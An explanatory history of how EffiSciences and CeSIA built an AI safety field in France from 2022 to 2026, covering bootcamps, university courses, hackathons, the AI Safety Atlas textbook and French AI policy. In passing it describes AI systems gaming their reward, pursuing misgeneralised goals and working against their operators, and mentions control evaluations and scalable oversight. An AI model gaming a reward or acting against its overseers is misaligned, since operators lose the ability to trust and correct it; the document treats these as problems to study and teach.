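# CeSIA and EffiSciences: building an AI safety field in France, 2022 to 2026

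## AI safety and France before 2022

EffiSciences is a French non-profit founded in January 2022 to direct scientific research towards the century's most pressing problems, starting with AI safety, biological risks and climate change. Its AI safety unit ran bootcamps and taught courses at leading French universities. In 2024 the Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA (CeSIA, or French Center for AI Safety), a Paris non-profit, grew out of that unit. CeSIA advises officials and campaigns in public, most visibly through the Global Call for AI Red Lines of September 2025, which urged governments to agree on what AI must never do. The main questions are how many safety researchers this work gave France, what the advice and campaigning changed, and how the world received the call. Most of the figures come from the organisations themselves, so it matters who counted and how.

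### AI safety and AI ethics

AI safety is work to prevent severe harm from advanced AI. The harm may come from people who misuse a system, for example to plan a cyberattack, or from a system that its operators can no longer control. Part of the work is technical, and it is difficult partly because engineers do not write the rules that a modern AI system follows. The system learns them from examples, a method called machine learning, and it may learn the wrong ones.

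*Investing in safe and trustworthy AI* (2023), a policy paper by Milo Rignell for the Paris think tank Institut Montaigne, gives an example from medicine. Some systems for diagnosing cancer sorted images of tumours by whether a ruler appeared in the picture, because doctors had more often placed one beside malignant tumours to measure them. Such a system may score well on the images its makers collected but fail in a clinic where nobody uses rulers. Researchers call this a lack of robustness. It is hard to catch in advance because the systems are opaque, meaning their makers cannot readily explain why a given input leads to a given output.

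Rignell's other main worry was specification, the translation of what people want into a goal a machine can pursue. Suppose a company wants to suggest videos its users will like, and rewards the algorithm each time someone watches to the end. The algorithm may then maximise its reward by favouring short or sensational videos, or ones that confirm what the viewer already believes. The damage is limited with a video feed, but Rignell argued that the gap between goal and intention becomes a major issue as systems grow more capable and act with less supervision.

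AI ethics overlaps with this but deals mostly with systems already in use and the people they affect. Its questions include whether a hiring tool discriminates, whether a company had the right to collect the data, and who is responsible for a wrong decision. An ethicist and a safety researcher could both study the video feed, but the ethicist would probably ask how it affects public debate, and the safety researcher what the same fault would do in a far more powerful system.

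AI ethics was an established subject in French universities, but AI safety was not. In a 2023 post on LessWrong, an online forum that hosts much of the discussion of AI risk, Dana, Ségerie and Berthet of EffiSciences wrote that AI ethics had academic approval, so professors could easily teach it and find support for research on it. They believed that the most scientifically grounded safety work could win the same approval, and that young researchers would then no longer have to choose between an academic career and AI safety. They also wanted the two fields to work together. In a funding request on the crowdfunding site Manifund, EffiSciences promised to build ties between them and to encourage "a healthier discourse than what we observe in other countries".

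### How a research field recruits

Field-building means recruiting, teaching and placing people so that a research or policy field grows. In this process, a student hears about a problem, learns the technical skills to work on it, finds a first internship with someone who can supervise the work, and eventually gets a research post. EffiSciences called its version of the process ExTRA, for exposure, technical upskilling, research and alignment (the effort to make an AI system's goals match human intentions).

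The shares of students who pass each step multiply. If, for illustration, 1,000 students hear a talk, a tenth of them train, a fifth of those find an internship, and half of the interns go on to a post, the result is ten researchers. Twice as many talks would produce twenty. With no internships, there would be no researchers, regardless of the number of talks. If there are only a few internships and the number is fixed, more students at the start only widen the choice of candidates. This may best explain why Dana and colleagues, although they were trying to grow a field, told other organisers to optimise "for a very small number of people", since only exceptionally able and motivated students would get through.

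After their first programmes, in 2022 and 2023, they reported that many of the students they had trained could not find a first AI safety internship, and that top students who wanted to stay in France found none there. EffiSciences' request on Manifund lists, among the ways the project might fail, training people who then struggle to find internships or jobs.

"Waste" is a little strong, though, because a trained student could apply abroad, for instance to SERI MATS, a research training programme in the United States, or use the knowledge in policy work. The loss most affects the aim of having a research field in France.

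### Where France trains its researchers

France educates much of its scientific elite outside the ordinary universities, in small, highly selective schools called grandes écoles. Most applicants spend two or three years in preparatory classes, which are heavy in mathematics for science students, and then sit competitive exams. A few campuses therefore hold a large share of the country's strongest young mathematicians, and a small group of volunteers can reach many of them by teaching a few classes.

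Two of these schools matter most here. The École normale supérieure in the rue d'Ulm in Paris (ENS Ulm) prepares students for research and teaching. The state pays many of them as trainee civil servants, who in return owe it ten years of service, including their years of study. ENS Paris-Saclay, south of the capital, is a separate école normale supérieure. Its master's programme in mathematics, vision and learning, known as the MVA, is a main training route for French AI researchers. Dana and colleagues called it the most prestigious AI programme in the country and expected many of its students to become top researchers.

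Graduates who stay in research can join Inria, the national institute for computer science and applied mathematics, which runs teams jointly with universities and grandes écoles, or a company laboratory. Facebook, now Meta, opened an AI laboratory in Paris in 2015, and Google and its subsidiary DeepMind followed in 2018. In 2023 two researchers from Meta's Paris laboratory and one from DeepMind's founded Mistral AI, which quickly became the French government's favourite example of a national AI company. A student who wanted to make AI systems more capable had a clear path from the MVA to a well-paid job without leaving Paris.

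In a funding request on Manifund, EffiSciences said that France had no such pipeline for safety until it started to build one. The claim holds only for safety as EffiSciences uses the word. Rignell listed among France's assets a large state-backed research project on trustworthy AI for critical systems, with industrial firms around it, and the country's experience in engineering software that must not fail. That tradition is about making a particular system dependable in a particular job. Rignell described the question of how to specify human preferences for general-purpose AI, meaning models able to do many kinds of task, as "strategic yet almost unexplored". He wanted the state to create a pool of talent by funding AI degrees only if they included a module on safety.

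### Effective altruism

Much of the early energy and money for AI safety came from effective altruism, an international movement whose members use evidence and reasoning to work out how they can do the most good. *Meetup Aix en Provence*, by the local French group Altruisme Efficace Aix-en-Provence, introduces the movement to newcomers in similar terms. Effective altruism first focused on charity, particularly on which charities save the most lives for a given sum. Some of its members came to think that preventing a global catastrophe would do more good, because so many lives are at stake and so few people work on it, and they made advanced AI their top priority.

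EffiSciences has personal and financial ties to the effective altruism movement. Its director, Florent Berthet, had earlier co-founded the national association EA France. Andréoletti, who co-founded EffiSciences while a doctoral student in evolutionary biology at ENS, writes in his profile on the movement's forum that he also helped start an effective altruism group at the school. Jonathan Claybrough of EffiSciences' AI safety unit was the speaker at a session on the movement held by the discussion series ai-phi. ai-phi's *Effective Altruism* describes EffiSciences as an association led from ENS. On Manifund, EffiSciences listed its most recent funders as Open Philanthropy, the largest foundation close to the movement, and Lightspeed Grants, a fast-moving fund for work on catastrophic risks.

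Despite these links, EffiSciences was not a branch of effective altruism. It presented itself to French universities as an association for scientific research with a social purpose, and it worked on climate change, which most effective altruists rank well below AI because many others already work on it. The influence is clearer in how EffiSciences measured its programmes. Effective altruists try to count only the good that would not have happened without them, and EffiSciences used the "counterfactual full-time equivalent", its estimate of the full-time work on AI safety that existed only because of what it had done. The organisers could not observe this number directly, so they had to judge what each trainee would have done otherwise.

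The connection also carried a risk. EffiSciences told potential donors that it would find it harder to attract talented people if AI safety, or the organisation itself, got a bad reputation in France.

### The government's position up to mid-2024

French AI policy in these years focused on research strength and economic growth. The government based its first national strategy on a report that the mathematician and member of parliament Cédric Villani delivered in March 2018. The Cour des comptes (2025), the state auditor, found that the first phase, from 2018 to 2022, concentrated on research and addressed only some of the issues Villani had raised. Ministers announced a second phase at the end of 2021 and put most of it into effect from 2023. Its central aim was to spread AI through the economy.

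France changed course on European regulation. According to Rignell, it was the first country to propose that the EU AI Act, the Union's general law on AI, should cover general-purpose systems such as the one behind ChatGPT. By the end of 2023, France had the interests of its own AI company to consider. That November, in the last weeks of negotiation, it joined Germany and Italy in opposing binding rules for the large models on which other products are built, and in proposing codes of conduct instead. President Emmanuel Macron complained that Europe risked regulating things it would no longer invent. France still voted for the final text in February 2024, which included duties for general-purpose models.

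The fullest account of official thinking came from a commission that Élisabeth Borne, then prime minister, set up in September 2023. According to CASD's *Report « IA : notre ambition pour la France »*, its purpose was to "help make France a country at the forefront of the AI revolution". The economist Philippe Aghion co-chaired it with Anne Bouverot, who also chaired the board of ENS. The commission held some 600 hearings and gave the president its 25 recommendations on 13 March 2024. They included a €10 billion investment fund for French AI and would have cost €5 billion of public money a year for five years.

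In *AI* (2024), the French Artificial Intelligence Commission discussed risk under the heading "Dedemonizing AI, without idealizing it". When it took up whether people should be afraid, it answered, "No, but as with any tool, we must be vigilant," and recalled that people once feared fast trains would blind their passengers. The commission accepted that AI makes errors, is useful to criminals and concentrates power, but it wrote, "Today's AI will not lead to the end of humanity." It called the prospect of an AI that threatens humanity hypothetical, said it might never materialise, and concluded that it "cannot constitute the alpha and omega of our approach to AI".

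Few people on the safety side would dispute the sentence about *today's* AI. Their concern is with later systems, on which the commission's position was less settled than its tone suggested. Elsewhere in the same document, the members advised the country to prepare for machines that surpass humans "in many, many areas". They expected this to happen gradually, and the risks they described were information bubbles, displaced workers and the power of a few companies. They did not discuss loss of control. The main question is whether people will have time to notice and correct problems as capabilities rise. The commission assumed that they would, but gave little argument for this.

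Its handling of the evidence also has weaknesses. The members summarised the May 2023 statement in which AI researchers and executives ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, but their footnote cited the Future of Life Institute's open letter of March 2023, which asked for a pause in training the largest models. They relied on a single study from RAND, an American research institute, for their view that AI makes biological weapons no easier to produce than an online search does. They only briefly mentioned an Ipsos survey in which 68% of French respondents favoured a pause in AI development.

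The commission placed great importance on open models, whose makers publish the trained parameters for anyone to download, because it thought they could help European firms compete with American giants and let outsiders inspect the technology. It conceded that open models cut the cost of producing disinformation by 70% and make it easier to create sexual images of people without their consent. But it reasoned that restricting new models would not reduce the risk, since models with these abilities were already circulating. That argument is fair for the abilities models had in 2024, but it doesn't apply to a future model with a dangerous ability that no published model has yet. A developer also cannot recall the parameters once people have downloaded them.

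The commission's fifteen members included Yann Le Cun, then Meta's chief AI scientist and a prominent sceptic of extinction warnings, and Arthur Mensch, the head of Mistral. The commission named Meta and Mistral as companies that had partly opened their models. The members served in a personal capacity and declared that they had worked independently of the government and parliament, but made no such declaration about the industry. They described the recommendations as a majority consensus, so individual members may not have agreed with every line.

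The mood extended beyond the government. In a summary the Sénat published in late 2024, parliament's joint office for science and technology wrote that AI feeds irrational anxieties as much as excessive expectations.

Still, because new risks might emerge, the commission called it "essential" that France be able to evaluate the most advanced systems, and it proposed a World AI Organization that would set binding standards for them. People far more worried about extreme risks wanted much the same. At the first global AI summit, held in Britain in November 2023, France and 27 other countries had already promised to identify and assess the dangers of AI. Britain and the United States moved quickly to build evaluation around threats to national security. In *Pour une autorité française de l'IA*, the think tank Institut Montaigne concluded that France had fallen behind and urged the government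 to set up an evaluation centre before the end of 2024.

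## EffiSciences' first programmes, 2022 to 2023

Andréoletti, one of EffiSciences' founders, wrote in his forum profile that growing a new organisation in one's free time was difficult, and asked readers for advice. Open Philanthropy described EffiSciences as a "university student group" when recommending a $9,600 grant for its work with students. By June 2023, a year and a half after its founding, the group had about 20 volunteers and four employees.

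Berthet was the director. Charbel-Raphaël Ségerie headed the AI safety unit and had led most of the AI projects from the start. Diane Letourneur headed the biological risks unit and taught a seminar on the subject at ENS in Paris. EffiSciences' third subject was climate change.

Open Philanthropy described all three subjects as related to existential risks, dangers that could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. In French universities EffiSciences instead used the phrase *recherche impliquée*, which roughly means research committed to society's problems. ENS de Lyon, another école normale supérieure, devoted a morning to this idea during a compulsory week for its first-year students in January 2023 (ENS de Lyon, 2023). The week also included climate workshops, a lecture by the anthropologist Philippe Descola and a play about alcohol and drugs. EffiSciences had 45 minutes to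 introduce *recherche impliquée*. Students then chose a 90-minute session on climate change, biological risks or AI safety, and the philosopher Stéphanie Ruphy ended the morning with a lecture on the philosophical foundations of this kind of research.

The Lyon timetable is one of the few records of this period that EffiSciences did not write. It supports the organisers' claim that elite schools were willing to include AI safety in their teaching, at least alongside better-known problems. But nearly all the attendance and cost figures come from the organisers' own LessWrong post of mid-2023.

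### The ten-day bootcamp

The AI safety unit considered ML4Good, or Machine Learning for Good, its best programme. It was a bootcamp, a short and very intense course during which trainees and teachers lived in the same house. The unit usually rented a lodge in the countryside for ten days and brought in two teachers and 16 to 20 trainees. By June 2023 it had run two camps in France, with 36 trainees in total. For the next one, from 31 July to 9 August 2023, EffiSciences took a large house in Chaignes, a village in Normandy, which it told applicants was 40 minutes from Paris by public transport.

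The unit designed the course for people new to machine learning but hoped that advanced students would enjoy it too. EffiSciences' *ai-safety-ml4g*, a set of instructions for trainees, includes a day-by-day outline. The outline is undated, but the instructions require a version of the software from March 2022, so it probably comes from the first camps.

On the first day, trainees learned the basics of PyTorch, a free programming library that many researchers use to build neural networks. A neural network is a long chain of simple calculations with many adjustable numbers, called weights, that store what the network learns. The trainees began with a convolutional network, a type suited to images, which passes small filters over a picture. The early filters typically respond to edges, and later ones to textures and shapes.

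The second day covered optimisation, which is how a network learns. The program measures the network's error on some examples and works out, for each weight, whether a small increase would make the error larger or smaller. It then changes every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error:

new weight = old weight − learning rate × slope of the error

The learning rate is a small number that sets the size of each step the program takes. The program takes many thousands of steps. If they are too large, it overshoots, and if they are too small, training takes far too long.

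The same day covered interpretability, the attempt to find out what a trained network has learned. ML for Good's *ML4G 2.0*, a later collection of the course material, includes exercises on Grad-CAM, which draws a heat map over a picture to mark the areas that most influenced the network's answer. For the tumour classifier that Rignell described, such a map could show that the network was relying on the ruler.

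On the third day, trainees studied the transformer, the design behind ChatGPT and most other language models, and wrote one from scratch. The program first splits a text into words or parts of words and turns each piece into a list of numbers. In a step called attention, it scores how relevant the earlier pieces are to each piece, converts the scores into shares that add up to one, and mixes the earlier pieces' numbers in those proportions. In the sentence "The doctor measured the tumour because it had grown", the numbers for "it" should draw heavily on those for "tumour". The program then passes the result through further layers, repeats both steps several times, and gives a probability for every possible next piece of text. Anyone can load a finished transformer with a few lines of code, but writing one teaches trainees which parts to examine when it behaves strangely.

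On the fourth day they experimented with GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, using tools from Hugging Face, a company that hosts trained models for anyone to download. The fifth day covered reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and learns from rewards. The video feed Rignell described learns this way.

The sixth day returned to interpretability, this time its theory. The later exercises again give an idea of the work. One deals with induction heads, parts of a transformer that continue a pattern from earlier in the text. If "Marie Curie" has already appeared and the model reaches "Marie" again, an induction head uses what followed the name last time to make "Curie" a likelier next word. This is among the clearer cases of researchers tracing a model's behaviour to particular parts inside it. The seventh day reviewed AI safety as a whole.

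The trainees spent the last three days on projects. They chose a topic from a list, spent a day reading existing work on it, and began working in groups on the tenth day, which left too little time to finish serious research.

According to Dana and colleagues, the technical sessions took about seven hours a day early in the camp. In the evenings, the teachers summarised AGI Safety Fundamentals, a reading course that many university groups used to introduce the field. They also gave talks on the safety literature, and machine-learning researchers came to present their work.

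### A shorter and cheaper MLAB

EffiSciences based the technical part on MLAB, a three-week bootcamp by Redwood Research, an American AI safety organisation. MLAB mainly taught engineering, meaning how to write and train neural networks. EffiSciences fitted this programme into ten days and gave more time to the ideas behind AI safety, so trainees had much less time to practise.

The organisers thought this was worth it. They believed that most of the camp's benefit came from getting people started in AI safety, and that trainees could continue technical learning afterwards in study groups and hackathons. A shorter camp also costs less. They put the cost at about €900 per participant and called this far cheaper than MLAB, but gave no figure for MLAB. At that rate, the two French camps together would have cost about €32,000. It is unclear whether the €900 includes the teachers' pay or the weeks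 of preparation.

EffiSciences told applicants for the 2023 summer camp that the programme should give them "an extremely solid foundation in deep learning" (machine learning with large neural networks), with which they could carry out research projects of their choice. A trainee at a later camp disagreed, writing in *Reflections on ML4Good* that ten days could not make anyone an expert in technical AI safety "or frankly even remotely competent". The trainee had repeatedly used the feedback forms to ask for more technical content.

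The disagreement may be partly about students' starting points. An MVA student, who already knows the mathematics and has probably trained networks before, could fill some gaps in ten days and then start a small project, while a beginner would have been introduced to seven difficult subjects in seven days. The organisers did not claim that the camp was a complete education, and their explanation for its length is much more modest than their advertisement.

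### Hackathons and talks

Hackathons, in which teams work on a set problem to a deadline, were among the unit's first big events, and the organisers later judged them the most harshly. They held the first in October 2022 with 42 AI, the AI association at the Paris coding school 42, and about 150 students came. Two safety researchers, Rohin Shah of DeepMind and Stuart Armstrong, gave talks, and the students worked on robustness under distribution shift, the problem that the tumour classifier would face in a clinic without rulers. The hackathons also introduced students to goal misgeneralisation, where a system keeps its skills in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal, because the wrong and right goals happened to coincide during training.

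The second hackathon, on the same topic, was held remotely with the Collège de France, a public research institution in Paris. It lasted two months and counted as coursework for an AI class.

Dana and colleagues concluded that they had spent too much time and money on the hackathons, which cost about €12,000, "and could have done way better". If the 150 students include both hackathons, that is only €80 a head, far less than a place at the bootcamp. But by the organisers' own count, only three of the students became highly involved in AI safety, against 16 of the 36 bootcamp trainees, so the hackathons cost about €4,000 for each such person and the bootcamps about €2,000. The comparison somewhat favours the bootcamps, because people who apply for ten days of study in the countryside are already keener than people who turn up at a hackathon. Many French institutions also first heard of EffiSciences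 through the hackathons, a benefit not included in these figures.

The organisers also thought they had given students the wrong task, because participants spent their time on PyTorch when they could have been thinking about what advanced AI might do. Dana and colleagues wrote that if they did it again, they would hold a "thinkathon", where participants engage deeply with the risks without having to write code. The bootcamp included both coding and thinking about the risks, but it lasted ten days and had a teacher for every eight to ten trainees.

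EffiSciences was much happier with four hackathons it hosted for Apart Research, which runs short research competitions on AI safety. Two were about interpretability, one about verification (checking that a system does what it should) and one about governance. EffiSciences booked a university room and Apart paid for the food, so the cost was almost nothing. Most participants already knew the subject and had two days to try some research of their own. Teams from EffiSciences won first and fourth prize in one interpretability competition and second prize in governance. By the time of the LessWrong post, none of the teams had finished and published their work.

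Talks reached the most people, about 250 students, but only about ten of them were still in contact with EffiSciences by mid-2023. The speakers adapted presentations by Shah for students with little knowledge of machine learning and described some existing research, which the organisers considered the usual way people become interested. EffiSciences also held a question session with Nate Soares, head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation known for its pessimism about controlling advanced AI.

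The organisers blamed the lack of what they called a fast feedback loop. A speaker in a full lecture hall cannot easily tell who is interested, who has misunderstood, or who would come to another event if invited. Dana and colleagues concluded that one-to-one contact seems to be necessary. The talks still helped EffiSciences get to know the schools, which made it easier to hold other events there later. The unit also invited two speakers for academics: Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of a standard AI textbook, and David Dalrymple, a safety researcher known as Davidad. Senior researchers attended, and according to the organisers some collaborations followed.

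The most prominent figure in the LessWrong post is that EffiSciences had reached 700 students in about a year. The attendances in the post add up to roughly 540, excluding the Apart hackathons, for which there is no figure. Nearly half of the 540 were at talks, which had weak results, and some students came to more than one event. The 700 is therefore best understood as the number of times a student encountered the subject, and for many this meant a single lecture.

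### Training days and study groups

The unit next tried to condense the main ideas of the Turing Seminar, its accredited university course, into a single day with less technical detail. Over three such training days, 45 students attended an intense series of talks on why AI safety matters, with examples of technical problems and possible solutions. Because this was a lot to take in at once, the organisers broke up the talks with many exercises and time for discussion.

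Each day cost about €100, all of it for food, or about €7 a student. Volunteers also had to prepare the talks, but they could reuse the slides, and they put the talks on YouTube in French. Dana and colleagues were optimistic about the format and planned to hold the days regularly. They also saw them as a good filter for the bootcamp. Someone who wants to spend ten more days on AI safety after a full day of it is a safer choice for a €900 place than someone who has only filled in a form.

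The Lovelace programme was for more advanced participants. In November 2022 the unit set up four groups of five students, most of them former bootcamp trainees, to work on AI safety projects. The members were to discuss their work every week and hold each other accountable. The organisers hoped this would reduce the need for mentors, who were scarce.

It did not work well. The groups that met online interacted less, had trouble finding times to meet, and soon stopped meeting. Some members, left to themselves, gave up for lack of time and motivation. Every group could ask the organisers for advice, but none did. This last problem is probably the most instructive, because students who have fallen behind may be embarrassed to say so or may not know what to ask, so offering help on request tends to miss those who need it most.

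Dana and colleagues recommended that similar groups set a minimum amount of reading or work for each week, meet weekly, and see a mentor at least once every three weeks. They had begun to test weekly in-person meetings themselves. From about April 2023, they gathered every Friday at ENS Ulm for the "Frid'AIs", where someone gave a talk, the group discussed it, and then everybody stayed to work side by side. Attendance grew from a couple of people at the start to about 15 after two months.

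The Fridays fixed several problems with the Lovelace groups. Nobody had to find a time that suited five people, and students could ask the person at the next table for help instead of sending a formal request. If one member dropped out, the others still had a meeting to go to. The format also cost little, but it only served people who could get to the rue d'Ulm every week. Two months was too short to show whether it would last, since many student groups grow quickly in the spring and are gone by the autumn.

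### Starting people off

The organisers' main conclusion from the year was that "kickstarting" students mattered at least as much as "upskilling" them. Upskilling meant teaching technical skills, such as how to write a transformer. Kickstarting meant getting students to start on a path into AI safety, in particular by helping them understand that they could do meaningful work within two years. A gifted mathematics student may find the risks of AI convincing and still do nothing, because the field looks like something for a few experts in California. Spending ten days at the camp with people already working in the field can change that impression.

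EffiSciences considered the bootcamp its most successful programme, even though it was much shorter than MLAB. Former trainees of the first camp founded a group in Lausanne and, with help from EffiSciences, organised their own bootcamp in February 2023, though they cannot have become experts in that time.

Two people who attended later camps described the effect in similar terms. The trainee who found ten days far too short to become competent also wrote that a participant might "ignite an internal spark", and most valued the chance for self-reflection, followed closely by the friendships. *My experience at ML4Good AI Safety Bootcamp* describes a camp in Britain in March 2024, where activities ran from nine in the morning to nine at night on most days. The other trainee left this camp with many contacts in the field and "a specific step-by-step plan for contributing", which they had lacked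 before. Both accounts are weak evidence, since people who write about a bootcamp online are likely to be among those it affected most.

A more serious problem with the evidence is that the camp taught and motivated people at the same time, so its results cannot show which of the two produced them. The organisers also chose the trainees from among applicants, some of whom might have gone into AI safety anyway. A fairer test would compare the trainees with applicants who only just missed a place, or compare a camp that mostly teaches with one that mostly discusses careers and risks. Dana and colleagues report neither comparison. They rely on their own judgement, which has some value because they spent the ten days with the trainees and kept in touch with many of them, but they had also designed the camp around this belief.

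The Lovelace groups are the best argument for caution. Most of their members had been to a bootcamp, which by the organisers' own theory should have got them started, yet many gave up within months. Students' enthusiasm seems to fade quickly when no one expects anything of them the following week. The organisers therefore advised others to give new trainees something meaningful to do straight after an event, such as a small research project or a direct role in the work, and to avoid sending them off to study more with no clear purpose.

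Later camps moved in the same direction. ML4Good, which by then had grown beyond EffiSciences, advertised a bootcamp in Colombia that set aside two and a half days for the project and also used the final days for career planning and one-to-one mentoring.

EffiSciences wanted to offer its own internships the following year, so that students could get their first research experience and then apply to laboratories or for doctorates elsewhere. It was also looking into opening an AI safety laboratory at a leading university in Paris. In June 2023 it had one research intern.

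## University courses, a textbook and bootcamps abroad, 2022 to 2026

EffiSciences ran ten-day bootcamps for student volunteers away from their universities. From the 2022–23 academic year, it also taught the Turing Seminar, a for-credit course on AI safety, at ENS Ulm, at ENS Paris-Saclay and in the MVA master's programme.

### The Turing Seminar

The seminar has ten two-hour sessions. Dana and colleagues adapted it from AGI Safety Fundamentals, a reading course that teachers also summarised in the evenings at the bootcamps, and added a lot of material on interpretability. Ségerie, the main teacher, made about a thousand slides for it.

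He began with what the best AI systems of the day could do, then turned to threat models, which are accounts of how a capable system might cause serious harm. The middle of the course covered how a system can end up with the wrong goal, how people can supervise work they cannot easily check, and what governments can do.

Students often confuse two ways a system can acquire the wrong goal. Rignell's video feed was a case of reward misspecification, where the designers reward the wrong thing. Goal misgeneralisation, which the hackathons had also covered, can happen even when the reward is right. Suppose a program learns a game in which the prize is always at the right-hand end of the level. "Go right" and "get the prize" earn the same reward, so the program may learn either one, and the designers can't tell which until they move the prize.

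The last sessions covered interpretability, first in image networks and then in transformers. Ségerie had reservations about this research and later published an essay called *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*.

Dana and colleagues do not explain how they graded the seminar, but they mention that they worked with other researchers to propose a final exam on AI safety in those researchers' courses. Like the hackathon with the Collège de France, this was a way to reach students who had never chosen a safety course.

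In the first year, 40 students attended the three courses. In a Manifund funding application, probably from the first half of 2024, the seminar's teachers wrote that 100 machine-learning master's students had enrolled the year before. *AI Safety Atlas*, a second Manifund application from early 2025, also gives about 100 students a year for ENS Ulm and ENS Paris-Saclay together. Enrolment therefore seems to have more than doubled after the first year and then levelled off. But the later figures are round numbers from funding applications, and they do not show how many students attended all ten sessions.

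The organisers wrote that the seminar "hasn't been a very efficient way of engaging people". Of the first 40 students, five wanted to learn more and two were going to teach the course the following year. By comparison, 16 of the 36 bootcamp trainees had become highly involved. Some of this gap probably comes from who signs up, since students may take a seminar for the credits, which the ten-day residential bootcamp didn't offer. The organisers also blamed the lack of AI safety internships in France.

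They still thought the course worth teaching because it gave them credibility with the universities and would make later collaboration easier. They also wrote that it proved that topics such as mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out the calculations inside a network, were scientifically mature enough to teach. Course credit shows that a department trusts the teachers and finds the subject respectable, which is valuable to a new field, but it doesn't settle whether the science is mature.

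Some evidence suggests that the good relations lasted. Ségerie soon shared the teaching with others, including Jeanne Salle at ENS Ulm. By the end of 2024 CeSIA had taken over the course. It was also helping to make an online course with ENS Paris-Saclay and holding about one small event a week, at ENS Ulm or online. Getting the course into a university had been surprisingly easy. Dana and colleagues told organisers elsewhere that if they had someone who could teach, a couple of emails to a university might be worth a try.

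### Was it the first?

In its launch announcement, CeSIA called its courses at ENS Ulm and the MVA "the only and first accredited AI Safety courses in France", and asked in a footnote whether the same was true of the European Union. Elsewhere in the announcement, it limited the claim to the safety of general-purpose AI and asked whether the course had been the first in continental Europe. By February 2026, Ségerie's biography in *Are We Losing Control?*, AI-Phi's notice for a talk he gave in Paris, described the ENS course, without the question mark, as the first university-accredited one in the EU on the subject. Neither text cites a survey of European courses.

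CentraleSupélec, an engineering school, offered a 15-hour course called *Sécurité de l'IA* on its Rennes campus in 2024–25. CeSIA uses the same phrase to translate "AI safety", but the course covers what English speakers would call AI security. According to CentraleSupélec, students learn how AI can help with cybersecurity and how attackers can make neural networks misclassify their inputs. The course has little to do with loss of control, so it does not weaken CeSIA's claim.

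German universities now teach the subject too. The closest match to the French course is at Tübingen, where master's students can earn six credits in a course on the safety of language models and AI agents. University of Tübingen's *AI Safety* gives its dates as April to July 2026, later than the French course. RWTH Aachen's *Safety in AI Seminar, Winter Term 2025/2026* announced a seminar for 20 students on topics such as robustness and verification. University of Freiburg's *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* describes a weekly seminar with the same title as a textbook that Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, an American organisation, published in 2024, so the seminar presumably also came after the French course.

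CeSIA's claim about France is therefore believable. Its claim about Europe may also be right, if it means a for-credit course specifically on general-purpose AI. That claim is much harder to establish, because a single catalogue entry from before 2022 in any of 27 countries would disprove it.

### The AI Safety Atlas

The teachers of the Turing Seminar were unhappy with the available reading. AI Safety Fundamentals gave students a list of links to blog posts and papers by many authors. Each was written for readers who already knew things explained elsewhere, so students followed one link after another to understand a single idea. Different authors also used different terms for nearly the same thing, such as "specification gaming", "reward hacking" and "proxy gaming". Markov Grey, who took part in several of these reading groups, saw about half the members leave by the fourth week. Often only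 two or three of the 10 to 12 members still came regularly at the end.

The teachers started turning their lessons into a textbook in 2023 and worked on it for seven or eight months without funding. *AI Safety Atlas* (Grey, Segerie et al., 2024), the resulting book, is free online and runs to more than 600 pages. Grey, who had written scripts for videos about AI safety, is the main author and was for a time the only person working on it full-time. Ségerie directs the scientific side. Salle and Charles Martinet, CeSIA's head of policy, also contributed. Vincent Corruble, a professor at Sorbonne University, and Fabien Roger, a researcher at the American AI company Anthropic, advised them.

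The book has nine chapters. The first three cover what AI can do and why it may keep improving, what could go wrong, and what people could do about it. Grey and colleagues sort the risks into misuse, misalignment (a system that does not do what its makers intended) and systemic risks, which arise when AI interacts with institutions such as markets or the press. The fourth covers governance, including company policies, national laws and international agreements.

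The technical part begins with three kinds of evaluation. Dangerous capability evaluations test what a system can do, for example whether it can help someone build a weapon. Propensity evaluations test what it tends to do when nobody pushes it either way. Control evaluations test whether safeguards would hold if the system were working against its operators.

The next two chapters, on specification and generalisation, cover the Turing Seminar's two ways that an AI can end up with a wrong goal. The eighth is about scalable oversight, the problem of supervising an AI on tasks where people cannot judge its answers. Developers usually train language models partly on human judgements of which answer is better, and this stops working once the judges can no longer tell. One proposed remedy is debate, in which two AI systems argue against each other before a human judge, in the hope that people can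 recognise a bad argument more easily than they can find the right answer alone.

Researchers can already test such methods with "sandwiching" experiments. They choose a task that the model does better than non-experts but worse than experts. The non-experts then try to supervise the model using the method under test, and the experts check the results. If the method works, the non-experts' answers will be close to those the experts would have given.

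The last chapter, on interpretability, distinguishes observing a network from intervening in it. Researchers can observe a network by training a simple program to read information, such as whether a sentence is true, from its internal numbers. If this succeeds, the information is present, but the network may not be using it. To find out, they can use activation patching, in which they run the network on two texts that differ in one detail, copy the output of one part from the first run into the second, and see whether the prediction changes. This gives stronger evidence that the part matters.

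The authors planned ten chapters in their 2024 application. They dropped one on agent foundations, the mathematical study of what it means to pursue a goal, and later said they would write it if they received the largest of the grants they hoped for. They also moved evaluations and governance from the end of the book to the middle, so a civil servant can now read the first four chapters and stop before the technical ones.

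Hendrycks's textbook covers some of the same topics as the Atlas, and Grey and Ségerie presented the two as complementary. His book is a broad introduction that draws heavily on safety engineering and the study of complex systems. It covers evaluations, monitoring and interpretability in one subsection. The Atlas goes into much more detail on the methods that researchers at AI companies and safety organisations are trying.

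#### Readers

The 2025 request reported that more than 400 students had used the Atlas in six months. It listed 250 a year at ML4Good bootcamps, about 100 at ENS Ulm and ENS Paris-Saclay, about 80 in the AI Safety Collab programme, and 30 to 50 at the University of British Columbia in Vancouver. The first two groups make up about three quarters of the total and were on courses that Ségerie had founded, so the Vancouver students are the best evidence that people chose the book on its merits. Their organiser called it the best and most up-to-date introduction they knew and planned to use it again. The Atlas team also learned of reading groups in Germany and Moscow only when members wrote to thank them.

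The figure of 250 people in a year for ML4Good looks more like a forecast than a count. Reaching it would have taken 12 or 13 camps of 20 people, and ML4Good did not plan that many until 2025.

The authors regularly asked readers for ratings. Newer chapters averaged 4.2 out of 5 and older ones 3.7, against a target of 4.5. They reported that 90% of bootcamp participants preferred an early version of the book to material from BlueDot Impact, the organisation that runs AI Safety Fundamentals, but did not say how many people they had asked. The participants attended the camp for free, and its founder had helped to write the book, which may have made their answers more favourable.

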